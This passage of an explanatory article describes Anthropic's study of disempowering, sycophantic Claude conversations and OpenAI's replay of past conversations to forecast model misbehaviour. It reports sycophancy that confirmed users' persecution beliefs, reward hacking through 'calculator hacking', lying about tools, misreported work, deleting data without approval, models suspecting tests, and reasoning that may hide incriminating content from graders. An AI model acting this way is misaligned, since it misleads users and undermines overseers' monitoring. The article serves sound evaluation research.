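| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for instance because of a crisis. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more severe any of these circumstances was, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for harm.

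Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total. To test the ratings, the researchers had a person rate 50 English conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for potential. If it did the same in the main study, the true rates are about 13% higher than the published ones.

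Rating errors of one level matter more for the severe rates. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Opus rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up about a quarter of the severe total. The severe rate of 1 in 1,300 is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but too uncertain to detect a small change between two models. Sharma and colleagues also say that their rates aren't precise estimates.

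Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, followed by those about society and culture and those about health, at roughly 5% each. The researchers had Claude describe each flagged conversation and used Clio to group the descriptions. In one group, people said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges. In another, Claude supplied romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

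Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs, followed by false precision about things it couldn't know. Invented facts were less common. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, which Claude could judge only from the user's account. Users usually asked for agreement and then built on it, so the distortion tended to grow during the conversation.

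The groups also revealed a mistake by the classifier without anyone having to read a conversation. The classifier was supposed to find people who treated Claude as their master, but one group consisted of people who made Claude call them "Master". However, the researchers found during development that group descriptions weren't always faithful to the conversations. The quotations in the descriptions are also illustrative, so they may not be anyone's exact words.

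### Why potential is not measured harm

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did after the chat. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could override the patient's wishes, but most doctors don't. Similarly, a person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be glad they sent it, while someone else may be hurt by advice that looked harmless.

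The researchers searched for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user saying that they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice won't go back and tell the assistant. The study also analysed each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow someone who came to rely on Claude over several months.

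To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary conversations. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with the sharpest rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was spread over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

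Who gives ratings, or why, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 300 are complaints about faulty code and 30 have worrying potential. If better models cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share with worrying potential rises from 3% to 3.75%. Shifts between subjects can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the subjects where it was highest. But people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, which would raise the rate even if its answers stayed the same.

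### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues found that 79.8% of the same ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. This was true across conversation topics, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously.

Timing could explain part of the gap. Thumbs-up rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Worrying conversations also became more common over that period, so a larger share of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. The effect is probably small. If worrying conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, timing alone would raise their thumbs-up share by about 0.9 percentage points.

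Conversation length is harder to rule out as an explanation for the ratings. Many of the groups the researchers describe involve conversations of 15 to 200 exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's answers seldom stay that long. Users may therefore give a long conversation a thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the distortion. The study also treats each rating as a judgement of everything up to that point, although the user may have been reacting to the last answer. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

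Experiments can answer that last question, and in those by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic advice more highly. The Claude study adds evidence from ordinary use, where people chose the subject and had something at stake. At the least, the distortion didn't put users off enough to lower their ratings.

Anthropic says the pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on the output. Conversations with signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted received fewer thumbs-up than average. This result depends heavily on the definitions, so it is weak evidence that people see through bad advice once they have tried it. For actions, the classifier's instructions required evidence both that the user had acted because of Claude and that they regretted it or felt that it hadn't reflected their own judgement. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with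 the result didn't count, so the remaining users were likely to give poor ratings.

The figure for value judgements deserves even less weight. The classifier found no confirmed cases in the 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers couldn't find a real example to test it on.

Conversations involving distorted beliefs were the exception to the reversal and still received more thumbs-up than average. For these, the classifier required only evidence that the user had adopted or acted on a false belief, not regret. A person who thinks Claude has helped them uncover a conspiracy has reason to be grateful for as long as they believe it.

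Even where regret lowers ratings, it is too rare to offset the approval. In the December sample, 13,172 conversations, about 0.9% of the sample, had moderate or severe potential to distort actions. Signs of regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of the sample, or roughly one conversation for every 49 with that potential. A developer who trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from conversations like these would receive far more praise for complete scripts than complaints about them.

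### A preference model on the same behaviour

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations ending in a request that invited a bad answer, such as one to confirm a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 in which a model told to give disempowering answers did so most often.

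Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. If the preference model picked the best of N answers without regard to whether they were disempowering, the share of disempowering picks would stay the same as N grew. If it avoided disempowering answers whenever it could, the share would fall quickly. For instance, if 80% of answers to a prompt were disempowering, all ten in a set of ten would be disempowering only 11% of the time.

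The share stayed roughly flat, but the average could still hide opposite preferences on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found with agreement about factual errors. The researchers say the model sometimes preferred a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, or on answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". This noise flattens the curve, so the preference model's real leaning could be stronger in either direction. The result also applies only to artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. Still, it suggests that further training against this preference model wouldn't have removed the behaviour.

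### From usage figures to training

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had used this kind of analysis to change a model. Its study of personal guidance had found that sycophancy was unusually common in conversations about relationships, and that users pushed back most often there. Researchers identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around these patterns. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave.

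Anthropic used this material for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both were less sycophantic than their predecessors in Anthropic's deliberately hard test, and the improvement extended beyond relationships to other kinds of guidance. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected, whereas Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier.

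The usage study changed training, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the new material caused the improvement. Many other things changed between the models, and Anthropic didn't train a version without the material for comparison. Claude was also used to find the problem, grade the training answers and score the results, so a form of flattery that Claude fails to recognise could go undetected at every stage.

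Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because people also hand over decisions by choice. Even a frank assistant could write every message someone sends in a relationship. Anthropic's safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and it suggests studying users over time to find patterns that aren't visible in single conversations. That would require the kind of personal record that Clio was designed to avoid.

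### Attacks and mathematical guarantees

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect safeguards failing in different places, so an attacker could try to make them fail together. For example, someone who knew roughly what a person had discussed might open many accounts and write dozens of similar conversations. Clio might then group the real conversation with the fake ones, and the group would meet the minimum size even though it contained only one genuine user. The remaining protection would be the models' ability to recognise and remove private details, and the attacker could write the fake conversations to interfere with that too. *CLIOPATRA* addresses the general risk of someone extracting private information from the summaries.

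Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It requires that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the chance of any published result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from that allowance. The guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote all the other conversations.

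The usual method is to add random noise to counts. With ε = 0.1, the noise on a simple count is typically about 10. That hardly matters to a group of 10,000 people, but a group of 10 could easily appear as zero or 20. Publishing the name of a group reveals that at least one person belongs to it, so the system also needs a threshold. In a standard design where each person contributes to one count, the threshold is

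1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With δ at one in a million, differential privacy in effect sets a minimum group size of about 132 people for ε = 0.1 and about 14 for ε = 1. Whether it hides more than Clio's minimum depends on how much protection the designer wants.

Tamkin and colleagues thought formal privacy guarantees would be difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) presents a Google system that provides these guarantees by limiting the information used to write the descriptions. A model first extracts keywords and a short statement of intent from each conversation. The system then groups the conversations with a differentially private algorithm and uses noisy counts to select keywords that are common enough in each group. It writes its summaries from those keywords instead of from the conversations.

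*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image generation, reports that Urania leaked minimal information compared with alternatives under an attack designed to tell whether someone's data was included. It also reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones, but preference is weak evidence of accuracy and doesn't show whether the summaries kept rare patterns. The privacy guarantee protects a person's contribution but not facts that many people share, so a summary could still reveal something sensitive about a whole community. If the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, someone with 50 conversations has much weaker protection.

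Keywords may lose the information that matters most for finding sycophancy. "Partner", "message" and "apology" could describe a conversation in which Claude talked someone into apologising or out of it. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper on private analysis, points out another common limitation, that earlier methods mostly count one attribute at a time. In Anthropic's guidance study, separate counts would have shown that 12% of conversations were about relationships and 9% were sycophantic, but not that a quarter of the relationship conversations were sycophantic, which was the finding that guided the training.

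### Consent and outside checks

Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which permits it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations, rather than asking users to consent to each study. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive. They consulted civil society groups, published how it works, and left out analysis by location to reduce the risk of misuse. But someone who would object to a stranger reading about their marriage may also object to a model summarising it for a study of sycophancy. Asking for consent each time would respect that objection, but the people who agreed might differ from those most at risk.

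Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on Claude.ai shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so researchers may read some of these conversations when they check a classifier. A user who only meant to say "thanks" may not have expected this.

Outsiders can't check most of the results. Sharma and colleagues presented their study at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and published their prompts, so other companies could measure the same behaviour in their own assistants. But outsiders can't get the original conversations to check the figure of 1 in 1,300 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

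In spring 2026, Anthropic let three groups run their own studies through the renamed tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but the groups were free to publish inconvenient findings. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data the groups received. In early results from the Oxford group, Claude's warmth tended to accompany positive feelings in users, and its refusals or disagreements tended to accompany pushback. The group can't tell from these results which caused which.

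The outside researchers chose the questions, but Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and Anthropic admits that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers couldn't, because each new set of results needed another privacy review, so they practised on public conversations instead. Some questions that worked well on those gave misleading categories when Claude applied them to its users' conversations.

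## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Besides counting the answers users received in past conversations, a developer can use those conversations to test a model that no user has seen. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published a full account in June 2026. Williams and Carroll had earlier led the laboratory experiments on gameable users.

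Suppose a user told GPT-5.2 about a plan to pay off a loan in eight years. OpenAI would delete GPT-5.2's reply, give the rest of the conversation to the next model and examine its reply. Nobody has to think of a test about loans, and users don't receive the new reply.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Staff draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete everything after it.
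2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Staff add any new kind to their list, fix the grader's instructions for every item, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and staff compare the results with the forecasts.

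The fifth step is rare in safety testing. A forecast of 12 cases per 100,000 answers can turn out to be wrong, unlike a score of 94% on a set of difficult prompts.

The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. People with embarrassing problems may prefer Temporary Chats, so the sample may contain too few of the personal conversations in which flattery does most harm. Software also removed identifying details, which may cause graders to wrongly flag responses for fabricated facts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

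### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and nine concerned misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned. For misaligned behaviour, graders also read the model's private reasoning.

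The study's 20 categories do not include sycophancy in general. The closest are reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging unhealthy dependence on the assistant, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well replay would predict ordinary flattery.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but these came too late to guide the launch.

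The researchers compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with two alternatives. The first assumed that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To turn scores on that set into forecasts, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, between the scores and the real rates of three earlier models. Three models provide very little data for fitting a line, so the second alternative was not a strong baseline.

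Each forecast received a penalty for how improbable it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and graders then find K cases in N real answers, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The test then calculates how often an average advantage at least as large as the observed one would arise if the two methods were equally good. In that case, each category's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign, so nine categories allow 512 patterns of signs. In the final comparison with difficult prompts, 24 of these patterns gave replay an average advantage at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.047.

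| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Errors corrected, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The last row includes corrections for two mistakes that the team found after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 268, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues say the final result against difficult prompts is not confirmatory, despite its p-value, because they already knew the outcomes when they made the corrections.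 The forecasts filed before release, the only ones a launch decision could have used, did not clearly beat either alternative.

Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. In the final figures, the median replay forecast and the median forecast of no change were both wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Across all three updates, the replay forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any forecast with a high rate for fabricated facts and a low rate for praise of extremism will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the old model's rates correlate with the outcomes about as strongly as the replay forecasts do.

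A few common failures also account for most of the penalty. Replay did very well on lying about tools, forecasting a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 when the real rate reached 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real rate was 322. Without fabricated facts, the total would have favoured replay, so the p-value of 0.66 is not strong evidence that the method is useless. But nobody has shown that it is generally better than assuming no change.

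### Predicting which way a rate will move

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more common than about its exact rate. In 13 cases across the three updates, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult-prompt tests did in seven.

Three of the six misses by the difficult-prompt tests concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer on that subject in those tests, so the tests predicted no direction. In the ten cases where both methods made a prediction, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the update with blinded forecasts. Replay was right in all four, and the difficult prompts in two.

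For smaller changes, replay had no advantage over the difficult prompts. It predicted the direction in eight of 14 cases, compared with nine for the prompts.

Before a launch, the developer has only the forecast and can't know which rates will change a lot. Based on the published rates, replay forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the real change was at least 1.5 times in seven. A large forecast change therefore deserves investigation, but it is much less certain than "12 of 13" suggests.

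The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the higher success rate, 92% (12 of 13), right after mentioning the 20 categories, but that figure covers only nine of them. The success rate for large changes in all 20 was 84%. The article also omits that the predictions did not beat simply assuming the rates would stay the same.

Still, replay has an advantage over difficult prompts when those prompts stop producing failures. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the forecast from them was only 0.7 unsafe answers per 100,000 in real use. The forecast from replay was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

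### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

Calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, and it was GPT-5.1's most common misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether human ratings contributed to it. The arithmetic may well have been correct, in which case users had little reason to complain.

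The researchers later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, and their automated audit found the habit, even though it was new with that model. A set of prompts collected from earlier models' failures would not have targeted it. However, the researchers already knew there was something to find. When they audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misalignment, as they had predicted.

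The forecast of the same habit for GPT-5.4 was the worst in the study. Replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, or three or four cases in 200,000 replayed conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the habit to become about 85% less common, but it more than tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This separates two sources of error:

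forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first factor reflects changes in the conversations themselves, such as new subjects or different earlier answers. The second reflects differences between the replay environment and the real product, because both use the same model and conversations. The two can cancel out. If new kinds of request double the real rate and the replay environment also doubles the rate it measures, the forecast will look accurate despite both errors.

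The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. OpenAI considers this good news, because it can improve its own software more easily than predict how people will use a new model.

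Changes in use still matter. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

### Emotional reliance and the missing next turn

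Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers, slightly below the old model's rate of 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1, two and a half times the old model's. Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast and the actual rate, since the forecast rests on about 21 cases and chance would typically move that count by only four or five.

This category covers answers that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. Replay may underestimate the problem because it stops after one answer. Suppose a new model is a little warmer than the old one. A lonely user responds by confiding more, and the model's next answer suggests that the user's friends don't understand them as well as it does. In a replay, the earlier answers all come from the old, less warm model, so the new model isn't tested on the messages users would have written in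 response to its own warmth.

Replaying conversations may have the same problem when testing for sycophancy. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. Old conversations contain plenty of pushback, but users were objecting to what the old model said. A new model might provoke different objections, or none if it agreed with the user from the start.

OpenAI says it replays only one turn because simulating several in preliminary experiments did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Simulating further turns requires another model to play the user, and that model may not reproduce the way a lonely person becomes attached to an assistant. Averaging over many categories could also hide an improvement in the few where users' reactions matter most.

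The missing turns can't account for the whole error. Their effect is part of the first factor in the equation, because GPT-5.4's own conversations already contain its earlier answers and users' reactions to them. That factor was never larger than about 2.5, but the error for emotional reliance was a factor of 3, so at least part of that error must have come from the replay environment.

### Forecasts for later models

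OpenAI called the method "still experimental" when using it on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and admitted that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. It was more confident by July, when it released GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a modified design in which staff replayed the same conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and compared the two. The comparison cancels out errors that affect both models equally, but not errors that suppress a habit only one of them has.

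The comparison forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that disallowed answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. It also forecast that the model would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for the number of categories. With 20 categories, that rule would produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

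The replay contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the replay had underestimated this behaviour 21-fold. The environment had improved since then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For several of the misaligned behaviours, the error was still too large to be noise.

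OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much, so that model lacked the fifth step, which can show a forecast to be wrong. OpenAI said it would prioritize making such checks possible in later system cards. An outside commentator still welcomed the new emphasis in *GPT-5.6*, arguing that being able to trick a model into a hateful statement matters little if such statements are rare in practice.

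### Whether the model recognises a replay

OpenAI researchers report that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replaying past conversations should reduce this problem, since a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by showing finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each was real or a test. They also had graders search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

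| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The conventional evaluations included mathematics competitions, programming benchmarks and invented scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. Obvious clues gave them away, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of OpenAI's own standard tests, including the difficult prompts, also come from real conversations, and the company says these don't have the problem. Replay therefore has this advantage only over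 artificial tests.

The slightly lower rates in replay may be a sign that replay is not fully realistic. A reply under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues says that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and suggests that this is why replay without simulated tools produced less suspicion than real use.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

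Conversations with coding agents are harder to replay because a single task may involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files and sending network requests. The files and services involved have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI instead has another model simulate what each tool would have returned. This simulator can read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses and read some network services without changing them. OpenAI tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. A judging model was shown the real and replayed endings of each task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them,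 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI checked one forecast for coding agents, at least informally. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data without approval. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size.

In September 2026 OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra. Graders flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The near-perfect match found with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT did not hold for a newer model working with simulated tools.

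The judging model also mistook Astra's replays for the real session 42.6% of the time. OpenAI gives this result more weight because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. But the result measures how well a judge can spot a replay, not whether Astra suspects one. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

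This second comparison is more persuasive, but it works only if a model that has suspicions writes them down. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The graders rely on that reasoning to recognise misaligned behaviour, so flags could have fallen partly because Astra leaves such information out.

### Public conversations as a substitute

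Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations through several of OpenAI's recent models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. Both work at OpenAI, which had the private data needed to check the results.

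For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But individual forecasts can be far off. In a larger comparison that added o3 and GPT-5, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

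The results were much worse for six kinds of failure common in agent-like work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so a few very large errors presumably account for much of the 37-fold figure. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind, and about two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two messages from the user. Such short exchanges are also unlikely to reveal emotional reliance or a model that gives in after repeated pushback.

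Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts, so a grader without the reasoning has little evidence of them.

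Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which don't share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97).

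The agreement is odd, because one method uses everyday requests and the other tries to provoke deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, but they favour neither explanation. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.
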